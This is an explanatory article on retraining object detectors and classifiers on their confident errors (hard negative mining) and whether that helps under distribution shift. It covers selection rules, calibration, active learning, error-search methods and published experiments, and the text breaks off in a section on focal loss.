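# Retraining classifiers on their confident errors: does it reduce failures under distribution shift?

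## Confident errors, distribution shift and the retraining loop

Retraining on confident errors is a way to improve a classifier or object detector after its first training. Engineers run the model on new data, collect its high-scoring wrong predictions, correct the labels, and train the model again with those examples included. The method dates from the 1990s, when face detection researchers called it bootstrapping; later researchers mostly call it hard negative mining. It was developed to cope with very large training sets, and the early results provide little evidence about whether it also makes a model fail less often in conditions unlike those of its training.

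Suppose an engineer trains a pedestrian detector on daylight pictures and then runs it on footage from a car driving at night. In one frame, the headlights light up a signpost at the kerb. The detector draws a box around the signpost and labels it "person" with a confidence score of 0.95.

A classifier assigns an input, such as a picture or a sentence, to one of several classes. A detector also gives locations by returning a list of boxes, each with a class and a score. The score is usually between 0 and 1, and is higher when the model's evidence for the class is stronger. The box around the signpost is a false positive, a report of an object that is not there. If the detector returns no box for a pedestrian, that is a false negative. A confident error is a wrong prediction with a high score, and the box around the signpost is one kind, a confident false positive. Once someone has marked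 that patch of the image as containing no person, it can be used in training as a hard negative, an example without the target that the model scores as if it had the target.

Ordinary training does not guarantee that a score of 0.95 means a 95% chance of being right. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If the detector is well calibrated, about 95 of every 100 boxes that score 0.95 contain a person. The other five are still confident errors, so a single signpost mistaken for a person does not prove bad calibration. If only 60 of every 100 boxes that score 0.95 at night contain a person, those scores are too high by 0.35 and the detector is also poorly calibrated.

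### Overlap and the standard measures

Before anyone can count a detector's errors, they need a rule for when a box matches a real object. The usual rule rests on intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of two boxes divided by the area they cover together:

$$\text{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{\text{area}(A \cap B)}{\text{area}(A \cup B)}$$

Two 10 by 10 boxes, one shifted by 5 along one side, overlap in a 5 by 10 strip with an area of 50. Together they cover 100 + 100 − 50 = 150, so their IoU is 50/150, or about 0.33.

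*Bootstrapping Face Detection with Hard Negative Examples* (2016) labels a detected region a hard negative if its IoU with every annotated face is below 0.5. Under that rule, a box that covers half of a real face can go into the training set as a non-face. A count of "false positives" can therefore include both detections where there is no face and badly placed boxes around real faces, and retraining on these two kinds of error may not have the same effect.

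Five measures recur in the experiments:

- Precision is the share of the model's reports that are correct.
- Recall is the share of real targets that the model finds.
- Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the score cut-off moves, and mean average precision (mAP) is its average over classes.
- Log-average miss rate, common in pedestrian detection, averages the share of missed people on a logarithmic scale over a range of permitted false positives per image, usually 0.01 to 1, so lower is better.
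- Expected calibration error groups predictions by score, takes the gap between the average score and the share correct in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its group.

Average precision depends only on how the scores rank the boxes, so halving every score would leave it unchanged. A detector can therefore improve on this measure while its confidence remains badly wrong, which matters for a method meant to remove confident errors.

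### What changes between day and night

The daylight pictures are the source data, which the model was first trained on. The night footage is new-domain data, which comes from the changed conditions the model will work in. Distribution shift is the difference between the two. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) divides such shifts into three kinds, according to which part of the joint distribution of inputs *x* and labels *y* changes.

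In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while the relation between input and label, p(y|x), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives changes in brightness and contrast as its example. A signpost photographed at night is still a signpost, but the detector has had little or no training on similar images.

In label shift, the class frequencies p(y) change but the appearance of each class does not. A larger share of a detector's reports can then be false, even if it treats each object the same way. Suppose a detector finds 90% of people and mistakes 1% of signposts for people. On a street with 100 people and 1,000 signposts, it makes 90 correct reports and 10 false ones, a precision of 0.90. Late at night, with 10 people and the same 1,000 signposts, it makes 9 correct reports and 10 false ones, and precision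 drops to 0.47.

Concept shift is a change in p(y|x), so the same input calls for a different label. For example, annotators may have labeled someone on a kick scooter as a pedestrian in the daylight pictures, while the operator of the night system wants that person labeled as a rider. Adding the corrected night errors to the old data would then give the model contradictory labels for similar pictures, unless someone also relabels the old data.

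Real shifts usually mix the three kinds, and knowing the mix before retraining helps in choosing a response. New labelled examples are an obvious response to unfamiliar inputs. When only the frequencies have changed, a different score cut-off may correct much of the problem.

### The feedback round

One cycle of the method is a feedback round. It has five steps:

1. Run the current model on data that it has not seen, preferably new-domain data.
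2. Select the confident errors among its predictions.
3. Give each selected example its correct label.
4. Add these examples, the selected set, to the training data.
5. Retrain the model, measure it on data that played no part in the earlier steps, and then stop or begin again.

Identifying a wrong prediction requires some form of label, so in practice the second and third steps are often a single step in which a person looks through high-scoring boxes and rejects the bad ones. The threshold for "high-scoring" differs between studies.

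Looking through a detector's boxes also turns up only false positives such as the signpost, and misses the pedestrian in a dark coat for whom the detector returned nothing. Unless someone labels whole frames, a feedback round on a detector mostly collects false positives, and repeated training on them may make the model less likely to report anything. Any claim of fewer false positives therefore needs a recall figure beside it. Classifiers are different because they give every input a class and a score, so a picture of a person confidently classed as "no person" can be selected like any other error.

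### Origins in face and pedestrian detection

Sung and Poggio (1994), in *Example-based Learning for View-based Human Face Detection*, described an early form of the loop. Their detector classified each 19-by-19-pixel window of an image as face or non-face. Faces were easy to collect, but practically every window of every photograph is a non-face, so the set of non-faces becomes intractably large even with a few source images. They therefore started with a small set of non-faces, trained the classifier, ran the detector on random images, added the windows it wrongly took for faces, and trained again. They expected the new examples to help the classifier by "steering it away from the mistakes it currently commits". The final database held 47,316 windows, of which 4,150 were faces.

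The detector worked well for its time. On 301 good-quality mugshots, it found 96.3% of the faces with 3 false detections. On 23 images of mixed quality containing 149 faces, it found 79.9%, missing about 30, with 5 false detections. Sung and Poggio traced most of the misses to low-quality newspaper scans and hand-drawn pictures. So on images unlike the mugshots that supplied most of its training faces, the detector failed mainly by missing faces, and adding non-faces to the training set does not address that. Sung and Poggio also tested different classifiers, distance measures and prototypes in their face model. But the experiments do not show how much the bootstrapping contributed, because they did not compare the harvested non-faces with randomly chosen ones.

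Rowley, Baluja and Kanade (1998), in *Neural Network-Based Face Detection*, adapted the procedure to a neural network that took pixels directly as input. They began with 1,000 randomly generated images as non-faces, then ran the partly trained network over 120 photographs of scenery with no faces in them, so every detection was an error and needed no hand labelling. A typical run selected about 8,000 of the 146,212,178 windows, or roughly one in 18,000. The network's output ran from −1 to 1, and any window above 0 counted as a false detection. In each round they drew up to 250 of these at random, without favouring the highest scores, so they were retraining on errors but not specifically on confident ones.

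Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs used the same approach to detect pedestrians in 2005, again because images contain so much background. Their classifier was a support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes by a boundary with a margin on either side. *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* (Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick, 2016) reports that detectors that scan every position of an image can face up to 100,000 background examples for each object.

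In 2010 Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues, in *Object Detection with Discriminatively Trained Part Based Models*, proved what the loop achieves for an SVM. Let *y* be +1 for an object and −1 for background, and let f(x) be the model's score, which here can take any positive or negative value. Each training example then adds a loss of

$$\max(0,\; 1 - y f(x)).$$

An example with y f(x) above 1 is on the correct side of the boundary, outside the margin, and has zero loss. An example with y f(x) below 1 is "hard", meaning that it is either misclassified or classified correctly but inside the margin. The algorithm trains on a small cache of examples, discards easy ones from it, adds hard ones from the full training set, and repeats. Once the cache contains every hard example in the full set, all the examples outside it have zero loss, so the best model for the cache is also the best for the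 full set. Felzenszwalb and colleagues showed that the algorithm reaches this point in a finite number of steps.

At best, mining produces the same model as training on the whole set at once, but with less memory. The proof does not cover performance on night images if the full set contains only day images, and it does not apply to neural networks. Shrivastava and colleagues note that, for models other than SVMs, researchers usually collect false positives only once and have no proof of convergence. Their own method selects examples during training, so that each update uses the image regions with the highest current loss.

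None of this early work was meant to solve distribution shift. A feedback round on new-domain data uses the same procedure, but the guarantee no longer applies.

### Active learning and self-training

Two neighbouring methods also run a model on unlabelled data and then retrain it, and they would treat the signpost quite differently.

Active learning usually sends people the examples the model is least sure about. One measure of uncertainty is entropy, which for a yes-or-no prediction is 1 bit at a score of 0.5 and falls towards 0 as the score approaches 0 or 1. At 0.95 it is about 0.29 bits, so the signpost would be far down the queue and the annotators might never reach it. Disagreement between several separately trained models is another measure, and it could catch the signpost if the other models scored it low. Retraining on confident errors instead starts with predictions scored near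 0 or 1, which the model's own uncertainty gives no reason to check.

Self-training uses the model's confident predictions on unlabelled data as training labels, instead of labels from annotators. If the model confidently mistook a signpost for a person, the signpost would enter the training set labelled as a person, and retraining would reinforce the mistake.

Jin, RoyChowdhury and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Hard Example Mining from Videos for Improved Object Detection*, made a comparison close to this contrast. They ran a pedestrian detector on unlabelled street video and kept the detections that scored above 0.8. Some appeared in one frame with no match in the neighbouring frames. Such flickers are usually false, so the researchers retrained the detector with the flickers as hard negatives and the steadier detections labelled as people. In a second run on the same frames, they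 labelled every confident detection as a person, including the flickers, which is self-training. The original detector had a log-average miss rate of 23.83% on the Caltech pedestrian benchmark. Self-training improved this slightly, and treating the flickers as negatives reduced it to 18.78%.

The better run still used the model's labels for the steady detections, so it was partly self-training too. The improvement came from correcting the labels most likely to be wrong. But the test images came from the same benchmark as the original training images, so the result is evidence about accuracy on familiar data rather than under distribution shift.

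### Did retraining help, and did the selection help?

Suppose the engineer adds 1,000 confident errors from the night footage and retrains, and false detections on fresh night images fall from 40 per 100 frames to 25. If recall has held up, retraining helped, but the improvement may not be due to choosing confident errors. The model has now seen night images for the first time, and almost any night images might have helped. The extra training may also have contributed. Jin and colleagues found that further training on the original data alone lowered their detector's miss rate from 23.83% to 22.4%.

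To separate these effects, the engineer needs a random control, which is the same retraining run with 1,000 examples drawn at random from the same night footage. If false detections in that run fall to 27, the new data and extra training account for 13 of the 15 and the selection for 2. If they fall only to 38, the selection accounts for 13. The two runs may still differ in effort, since finding 1,000 confident errors can mean checking many times that number of predictions.

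Published figures often show that retraining helped, but not whether the hard examples were worth seeking out. *Fine-grained Categorization and Dataset Bootstrapping using Deep Metric Learning* (2015) reports that a classifier of 620 kinds of flower improved by 6.9% on the original test set after a round in which people checked candidate pictures from Instagram. New flower pictures accounted for 3.4% and hard negatives, pictures that the checkers had marked as false positives, for 3.5%. This breakdown does not compare the hard negatives with an equal number of negatives drawn at random, so it cannot show whether choosing hard ones made a difference.

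## How errors are found and selected

A detector can return thousands of boxes in a night of driving, so engineers need a selection rule that a program can apply to most of them, with people reviewing only the doubtful ones. The rule below assumes that annotators have already drawn boxes around the real objects in the new-domain frames.

1. Match each detection to the nearest labelled box, meaning the one with which it has the highest IoU. That value is the detection's best IoU. If it touches no labelled box, its best IoU is 0.
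2. Apply a score threshold, for example 0.80, and drop everything below it.
3. Apply two IoU thresholds. A best IoU below 0.10 suggests a false object, and one from 0.10 to 0.50 suggests a badly placed box. A box at 0.50 or above is on a real object, so drop it if the class is right and correct the class if it is wrong.
4. Check the label. A person looks at each remaining detection and decides whether the object is really absent.
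5. Remove near-duplicates, so that one object does not fill the selected set.

The overlap bands in step 3 come from *TIDE* (2020), a toolbox that sorts a detector's errors by type. Adeniji (2026), in *Investigating White Blood Cells as a Source of False-Positive Malaria Parasite Detection*, applied them to blood-smear images. Adeniji matched detections to labelled parasites in descending order of score, requiring an IoU of at least 0.50, and counted any later detection of the same parasite as a duplicate. A duplicate lowers precision, but it is not useful as a hard negative because its box contains a real object. Adeniji kept every detection that scored 0.10 or more to give a full account of the errors. A feedback round on confident errors needs a much higher threshold.

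Step 5 matters most with video. At 30 frames a second, a signpost that stays in view for four seconds can produce 120 nearly identical false positives, and nine signposts could fill a selected set of 1,000. Engineers can group detections that show the same object in successive frames or have very similar image features, and keep one or two from each group. They should do the same to the random control. Otherwise the two runs differ in variety as well as in the choice of errors, and either difference could explain a better result.

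### Badly placed boxes and missing labels

A best IoU near 0 means that the detector reported an object where the annotators marked none. At an IoU of 0.25, it has usually found a real object but drawn the box badly. For example, a box that contains a pedestrian's whole labelled box but is twice as wide and twice as tall has four times the area, so the IoU is 0.25. *A Full-Stage Refined Proposal Algorithm for Suppressing False Positives in Two-Stage CNN-Based Detection Methods* (2025) describes the same problem in ordinary detector training, which classes a sample as negative when the union is much larger than the overlap. This is common with pedestrians because they appear at so many sizes.

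The right correction for the oversized box is a tighter box. If an engineer instead adds the oversized box to the selected set as background, the model gets a picture of a complete person labeled "no person". The face detection rule that treats every box with an IoU below 0.5 as a non-face allows this mistake.

The rule also misclassifies some detections in the lower band. If a pedestrian's labelled box is 60 by 180 pixels and the detector draws a 20 by 25 box around the head, the IoU is 500/10,800, or about 0.05, and the head is counted as a false object. Checking what share of the detection's area lies inside a labelled box helps identify such cases, since the share is 100% for the head and 0% for an isolated signpost.

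Labels can also be missing. *Decoupled Pipeline with Proposal Reranking and Score Fusion for Positive-Unlabeled Marine Species Detection* (2026) reports that many apparent false positives in underwater images were real animals that nobody had labelled or that belonged to species outside the competition's 32 classes. According to the paper, a broad negative class built from them would teach the model to suppress real animals. In *Towards Large Scale Geostatistical Methane Monitoring with Part-based Object Detection* (2025), reviewers checked the top-scoring detections of bio-digester sites. One iteration yielded 100 hard negatives and 149 real sites that were missing from a database of 203.

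A program can help to decide where people should look. *Confident Learning for Object Detection under Model Constraints* (2026) groups labelled and predicted boxes that overlap, and gives each group a label-quality score. For one class, let *Y* be 1 if the annotators marked it and 0 if they did not, and let *P* be the model's probability for it. The score is

$$s = YP + (1-Y)(1-P).$$

The method then combines the scores for all classes, giving the lowest scores the most weight, and selects the lowest-scoring groups for inspection. Suppose the detector classifies a signpost as a person with 0.95 confidence. The signpost has no "person" label, so its score for that class is 0.05. A real pedestrian whom the annotators missed, also detected with 0.95 confidence, gets the same score. A low score indicates that the label and prediction conflict, but a person has to look at the image to determine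 which is wrong.

### Entropy and disagreement

The entropy that active learning uses to rank examples has a general form for any number of classes. If the model gives class *k* the probability $p_k$, the entropy in bits is

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k.$$

It depends only on the model's probabilities and is low whenever one of them is near 1, even if the prediction is wrong.

Measuring ensemble disagreement requires several models, usually trained from different random starting points. Suppose five detectors score the signpost as "person" at 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.50 and 0.40. Their mean is 0.71 and their standard deviation, a simple measure of disagreement, is 0.22. Monte Carlo dropout is a substitute that takes less compute. It runs a single model several times with randomly chosen units switched off and measures how much the outputs vary.

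Mutual information separates disagreement from doubt that all the models share. For *M* models with outputs $p_1, \ldots, p_M$, it is the entropy of the average output minus the average of the separate entropies:

$$I = H\!\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m\right) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m).$$

For the signpost, the entropy of the five detectors' average score is 0.87 bits and the average of their individual entropies is 0.69 bits, so the mutual information is 0.18 bits. If all five detectors had scored it at 0.71, the entropy of the average score would still be 0.87 bits, but the mutual information would be zero. In that case the image may be ambiguous, and more training might not help.

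An ensemble can catch a confident error that entropy misses if the error depends on chance features of a particular training run. But models trained on the same data can also make the same errors. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a classifier trained on black dogs and on white and brown cats. Colour alone separates the two classes in training, so the classifier confidently labels a white dog as a cat. Five models trained on those pictures could all make this mistake, with almost no disagreement between them.

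A single error of this kind can disrupt a rule based on uncertainty. *DICOM De-Identification via Hybrid AI and Rule-Based Framework for Scalable, Uncertainty-Aware Redaction* (2025), on removing identifying details from medical images, sets its threshold at the highest uncertainty for which no accepted box has an IoU below 0.5. One badly wrong box with almost no uncertainty would push the threshold close to zero, and the rule would then reject most of the correct boxes.

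A different kind of model can also help find shared errors. In *Generative Verification*, Zhang and Gong (2026) crop the image to each predicted box and run a separate generative model on the crop several times. The model labels the crop from its pixels, without using the detector's confidence, and they count how often its label matches the detector's. A signpost mistaken for another object, a badly placed box and a correct box with the wrong class should all produce disagreement, and they rank confident detections that fail the check first. Over several rounds of selecting images this way, labelling them and retraining, the detector gained about one point of mAP per round on the COCO benchmark of everyday objects, outperforming selection by entropy and by ensembles. On the PASCAL VOC benchmark, methods that select for variety overtook it in later rounds. The gain cannot all be attributed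 to confident errors, because the check also finds misplaced boxes.

Choosing images by output entropy can work worse than choosing them at random. *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* (Nakaya, Higuchi and Ishida, 2026) describes an experiment that started with a small detector trained on 5% of the available images and raised the labelled share to 25% in four steps. In all four settings (two datasets, with two pairs of random seeds each), entropy gave a lower mAP than random choice, by about 0.5 to 0.9 points averaged over the whole learning curve. Uncertain images can be repetitive, badly labelled or too hard for the current model to learn from. The test images came from the same datasets as the training images, so the experiment did not test entropy under distribution shift.

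### Six detections sorted

The invented detections below come from the night footage. The first column gives the true contents of each box, which the engineer does not know in advance. The spread is the standard deviation of five detectors' scores.

| Detection | Score | Ensemble spread | Best IoU | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Signpost lit by headlights | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.00 | Keep |
| B. Pedestrian in an oversized box | 0.91 | 0.14 | 0.25 | Review |
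| C. Pedestrian whom the annotators overlooked | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.00 | Review |
| D. Pedestrian in a well-placed box | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.82 | Discard |
| E. Bin bag | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.00 | Discard |
| F. Poster of a man, beside a real pedestrian | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.07 | Keep |

The thresholds are 0.80 for the score, 0.10 for the spread, and 0.10 and 0.50 for the IoU. "Keep" means the detection becomes a hard negative after one quick look. "Review" means an annotator studies the whole frame before deciding.

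Detection E scores too low to be a confident error, and D is correct. B overlaps a real person enough to need a better box. A, C and F all score highly where nothing is labelled. The five detectors disagree about A and F, the signpost and the poster, which makes a false positive more likely. They agree about C, so either the annotators missed a person or all five detectors made the same mistake. Either possibility is worth an annotator's time, so discarding C because of its low spread would be a mistake.

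Ranking these six by entropy would give a very different order. Calculated from the score column, entropy runs from 0.99 bits for the bin bag to 0.19 for the correct detection D, with the signpost fifth at 0.29. An engineer who used this ranking and could label only three would choose the bin bag, the poster and the oversized box.

Lowering the score threshold to 0.50 adds the bin bag, which is a false positive but not a confident one. Raising it to 0.90 removes the poster. At 0.96, only D passes, and D is correct, so the selected set is empty.

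Raising the spread threshold to 0.15 moves the poster to review, which adds work. Lowering it to 0.02 moves the overlooked pedestrian from review to keep, and then only the quick look prevents a real person from being added to the training set as background.

Raising the lower IoU threshold to 0.30 turns the oversized box around a pedestrian into a hard negative. Reducing it to 0.05 sends the poster to review, because its box slightly overlaps the man next to it. If the upper threshold drops to 0.20, the oversized box counts as correct, so nobody repairs it.

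No setting is right for all six, so an engineer can choose the thresholds by labelling a few hundred detections in full and counting how many real people each setting would label as background. The engineer should then leave those detections out of the final test.

### Searching when labels cost money

If nobody has labelled the new footage, the program has no boxes to compare detections against, so a person must judge every suspected error. The data itself sometimes contains evidence of errors, such as the flickering detections in video that Jin and colleagues used. Otherwise, the simplest method is to check confident predictions at random, and the number of checks needed depends on calibration. If 95% of the predictions that score 0.95 are correct, a person must check 20 on average to find one error, compared with 2.5 if only 60% are correct. Finding confident errors therefore takes fewer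 checks when a shift has made the model badly overconfident.

Many researchers call the errors a model makes with high confidence "unknown unknowns" and those it makes with low confidence "known unknowns". Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* gives the example of a model that labels whether photos show a cat. A person checks the low-confidence labels, but nobody checks the high-confidence ones.

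In *Beat the Machine* (2011), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost paid people to find these errors in two web page classifiers, one for hate speech and one for adult content. Less than 0.1% of pages contain hate speech. If a classifier is right on 95% of each class, a random sample of 20,000 pages contains about 20 with hate speech, and the classifier misses one of them. Checkers searching the sample for that page would also have to look at around 1,000 harmless pages that the classifier had wrongly flagged.

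Attenberg and colleagues instead asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, to submit pages that would fool the classifier. In the first design, workers waited up to several hours for a verdict and mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because these were the easiest errors to find. The researchers then showed the classifier's answer immediately, created a separate task for finding offensive pages that it had passed, and paid larger bonuses for errors made with more confidence, up to 50 cents for a completely confident error. Separate human judges confirmed each case.

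Workers could search the whole web for a classifier's weaknesses and submit only promising pages. More than 25% of the pages they submitted for the adult-content classifier were errors, and 27% for the hate-speech classifier, compared with 16% and 9% when people inspected a sample spread evenly over the range of confidence scores. A quarter of the errors the workers found were pages that the classifier had passed as harmless with 100% confidence. The comparison measures how many errors each method found per page checked, and does not count the time the workers spent searching.

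Attenberg and colleagues trained new models on the submitted errors alone, rather than retraining the original classifiers, to see whether the errors had anything in common. These models did well in cross-validation, but a model trained on the workers' finds did poorly on errors from the stratified sample, and vice versa. The workers had found coherent groups of errors that differed from those near the decision boundary. But the researchers warned that giving a model too many of its biggest mistakes can be catastrophic for learning, as when a few extreme points pull a fitted line away from all the others.

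A later paper, *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models*, gives the workers more guidance. Its method first learns simple rules that approximate the model's confident predictions, then asks people to find cases that break a given rule.

Lakkaraju and colleagues automated the search through a fixed pool of unlabelled examples. They chose one critical class, for which false positives are costly, and kept the examples that the classifier had placed in it with a confidence above 0.65. Their method first divides these examples into partitions, so that those in one partition have similar features and similar confidence. It then treats the choice of partition as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who must decide which slot machine to play next. Each query draws one example from a partition and buys its true label, and the return is

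$$u(x) = \mathbb{1}[\text{the prediction is wrong}] - \gamma \cdot \text{cost}(x),$$

where the first term is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the weight of the labelling cost, here 0.2. After one draw from every partition, the algorithm picks the one with the highest sum of its average return so far and a bonus for having had few draws. It also discounts old returns as a partition runs out of examples.

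The method depends on confident errors clustering together. In four datasets, Lakkaraju and colleagues found these errors more concentrated in the method's partitions than in random partitions of the same sizes, with entropy 32–37% lower. One dataset involved a real shift, from electronics reviews to book reviews. With a budget of 20% of the pool, the full method had lower cumulative regret than random selection or picking the least confident examples. Cumulative regret is the total shortfall against a policy that always draws from the partition with the best expected return. The researchers suggested that the errors could be used for retraining, but did not try it.

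One drawback is that, having found a rich partition, a bandit tends to stay there. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, showed that the first five errors from the best bandit policy in a cat-and-dog task were close to repeats, mostly tabby cats near a cage. Their alternative values a set of errors by how much of the pool it helps to explain. If *S* is the set of confident errors found so far and $c_x$ is the classifier's confidence on example *x*, the value is

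$$U(S) = \sum_x c_x \max_{q \in S} \text{sim}(x,q),$$

where the similarity sim falls from 1 towards 0 as two examples become less alike. An exact copy of an error already in *S* adds nothing, because it cannot raise the maximum for any *x*. The value of each new error can only shrink as the set grows. Because of this property, a search that knew where all the errors were, and always took the one that added most, would come within a constant factor of the best possible set. A real search has to estimate where the errors are, so that guarantee does not extend to it.

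On four datasets, Bansal and Weld's greedy search achieved 24% to 46% more of this value than the bandit. It achieved 48% to 74% as much as the all-knowing search, averaging 60.9%. Lakkaraju and colleagues had not designed the bandit for this objective, and it did worse even than picking the least confident examples, so the margin mainly reflects the two searches' different aims. Bansal and Weld did no retraining. They wanted to help users understand a classifier's limits, and wrote that active learning was probably more suitable for improving it. But variety is also useful in a set selected for retraining, and their search removes near-duplicates.

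Both automated searches count every error above a confidence of 0.65, although a well-calibrated model should be wrong on 30% of its predictions at 0.70. Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, argued that a search earns credit only for errors beyond that number. For a set of queries *Q* with confidences $\hat p_q$, their measure is

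$$\text{SDR} = \frac{\text{number of errors found}}{\sum_{q \in Q}(1-\hat p_q)}.$$

Fifty queries at a confidence of 0.80 should yield 10 errors. If a search finds 20, its standardized discovery ratio (SDR) is 2.

Their own search measures how easily a prediction changes. For each image, the program finds a small change to the pixels that makes the classifier switch class. The adversarial distance is the size of that change minus the average for images of similar confidence. People label the images with the lowest values first, because a confident prediction that changes unusually easily may depend on a fragile cue, such as pale fur taken as a sign of a cat. The search itself needs no labels, but the program has to run the classifier many times on every image in the pool.

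Bennette and colleagues first corrected the classifiers' calibration on validation data, then ran each search 1,000 times with 50 queries. On cats and dogs, their search found four times the expected number of errors after 20 queries and more than twice the expected number after 50. The bandit, the coverage search and random sampling all found close to the expected number on this dataset and on one of footwear, so clustering was barely better than chance by this measure. Fifty queries may be too few for a bandit, though, because it uses the first ones to try each partition once.

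The third dataset was the most relevant to distribution shift. Bennette and colleagues trained a classifier on colour photographs of faces and ran it on greyscale versions, and accuracy dropped from 98% in validation to 81%. Even random sampling of confident predictions found errors at nearly twice the expected rate. The adversarial search did better still, but such a search has less of an advantage over random sampling when confident errors are this common. Bennette and colleagues did not retrain on the errors and left their use to future work.

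These four projects measured how well a search finds errors, but none tested whether training on those errors improved the classifier. A result from Nakaya and colleagues is a reason not to assume it would. Starting from the same detector, they compared two ways of choosing the next 5% of images to label. One chose images with unusual internal features. The other chose images by estimating which errors each contained and how much those errors lowered average precision. On driving scenes, the unusual images contained more errors, about 86 per image against 83, but retraining on them gave an mAP 0.31 points lower. On everyday scenes, the error counts were almost equal and the gap was 0.63 points. With more than 80 errors per image, the counts must include many low-scoring boxes, so this was not a direct test of confident errors. It does show that the number of errors in a selected set is a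 poor guide to the set's value for retraining.

### Objects that the detector misses

The selection methods for detectors all start from a box the detector has returned, so they can't select objects it missed, such as a pedestrian in a dark coat. Ensemble disagreement helps only if another detector finds the pedestrian.

When conditions change, missed objects may do more of the damage than false positives. *Active Domain Adaptation with False Negative Prediction for Object Detection* (Nakamura, Ishii and Yamashita, 2024) compared two detectors on Cityscapes, a set of street images from car cameras. One had trained only on KITTI, a similar set from different places and cameras, and the other on fully labelled Cityscapes images. Their false positive errors differed by 1 point, and their missed-object errors by more than twice as much. Adapting the first detector with unlabelled Cityscapes images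 reduced the misses considerably, but they still outnumbered false positives. In a case like this, a feedback round that collects only false positives addresses the smaller share of the errors.

Nakamura and colleagues added a small network that predicts how many objects the detector will miss in an image. It takes the detector's internal features, averages them over the image and outputs one number, $\hat n(x)$. On labelled images the true number, $n(x)$, is the count of labelled objects with no detection of the same class that overlaps them enough. The network trains to minimise

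$$(\hat n(x) - n(x))^2.$$

The detector stays fixed during this training because changing it would change $n(x)$. The program then ranks the unlabelled images by the product of four quantities: the predicted number of misses, the variation in box positions under Monte Carlo dropout, the average entropy of the class predictions, and a measure of how typical the image is of the new domain. Annotators label every object in the chosen images, including those the detector missed. Selection and retraining run for five rounds.

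Nakamura and colleagues tested this on a shift from Cityscapes to daytime images from BDD100K, a large collection of driving scenes. The table gives the mAP they report for different shares of labelled images.

| Share labelled | Random | Entropy | Entropy and predicted misses | All four quantities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 33.8 | 36.2 | 38.4 | 37.4 |
| 0.3% | 35.3 | 37.1 | 39.3 | 41.4 |
| 0.5% | 37.4 | 40.5 | 41.7 | 42.6 |
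| 1% | 39.5 | 44.7 | 43.9 | 45.1 |
| 3% | 45.5 | 49.2 | 48.4 | 49.2 |
| 5% | 48.3 | 51.1 | 51.0 | 50.9 |

The random column is the control, and all three selection methods beat it at every budget. Adding predicted misses to entropy raised the score by 1.2 to 2.2 points at budgets up to 0.5%, but lowered it by up to 0.8 points at larger budgets. A likely reason is that with few labels the detector still misses many objects in the new domain, while with more labels its uncertain boxes are enough to guide selection.

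Entropy did much better here than in the experiments of Nakaya and colleagues, where it lost to random selection. This may be partly because Nakamura and colleagues first adapted their detector to the new domain and then kept training it on both labelled and unlabelled images. A method that ignores confident errors can still help a detector under distribution shift, so a fair test of selecting confident errors should include an uncertainty-based run as well as the random control.

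The evidence for the miss predictor itself is weaker than the table suggests. With 0.5% of images labelled, leaving the predictor out of the product lowered average precision from 63.1 to 61.8 when moving from KITTI to Cityscapes, and from 58.4 to 57.4 when moving from computer-game images to Cityscapes. In the second case, leaving out any one of the other three quantities raised it above 58.4, so the four did not combine well.

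The network also learns mostly from source data, because few new-domain images have labels at that stage. If the detector's features contain no trace of a person in a dark coat, the network cannot predict the miss. The network outputs one number for the whole image and no location, so annotators still have to search the frame. An engineer who wants missed pedestrians in the selected set has to pay for fully labelled frames. Choosing some of those frames at random would also reveal misses that the network does not predict.

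## What theory predicts

A detector first turns its evidence for a class into a number *z*, the logit, which can take any value. It then converts the logit into a score between 0 and 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Engineers usually train it to minimise binary cross-entropy, which is a loss of −log *p* for an example that contains the target (*y* = 1) and −log(1 − *p*) for one that does not (*y* = 0). The derivative of this loss with respect to the logit is

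$$\frac{dL}{dz} = p - y.$$

Each training step moves the logit in the direction opposite to this derivative, so the derivative's size measures how much influence an example has on the step. The signpost that scored 0.95 as a person and a patch of road that scored 0.05 both have *y* = 0, so their derivatives are 0.95 and 0.05, and the signpost has 19 times as much influence. The signpost's loss is 3.00 and the road's is 0.05.

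The main theoretical argument for retraining on confident errors is that they change the model more than randomly drawn examples do. If nearly every background patch in the night footage already scores close to 0, then retraining on 1,000 random patches will barely change the model. An example's pull on the model never exceeds 1, and each of 1,000 confident false positives will have a pull close to that limit.

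The advantage over uncertain examples is much smaller. A background patch that scores 0.50 has a pull of 0.50, so the signpost pulls only 1.9 times as hard. The advantage also depends on knowing that the prediction is wrong. Before labeling, a calibrated prediction with score *p* has an expected pull of 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.50 at a score of 0.50 but only 0.095 at 0.95. Engineers who use active learning must choose examples before they have labels, so they have good reason to prefer uncertain ones.

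Retraining on one signpost is only useful if it also lowers the scores of other signposts. In a linear model, where the logit is a weighted sum of an example's features *x*, a training step of size η on that example changes the logit of another example *x′* by

$$\Delta z(x') = -\eta\,(p-y)\;x \cdot x'.$$

The product *x · x′* is large when the two examples have similar features. One training step on the signpost therefore also lowers the scores of other signposts lit by headlights. It lowers the scores of pedestrians lit by headlights too, to the extent that their features resemble the signpost's. A small training step in a neural network has approximately the same effect, with the gradients of the logit in place of the features.

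### Hard example mining and the focal loss

A detector examines so many regions that the easy ones can together influence training more than the confident errors do. Suppose 100,000 background regions score 0.01 and 50 score 0.95. If each region's influence is proportional to its score, the easy regions have a combined weight of 1,000 and the confident errors have a combined weight of 47.5.

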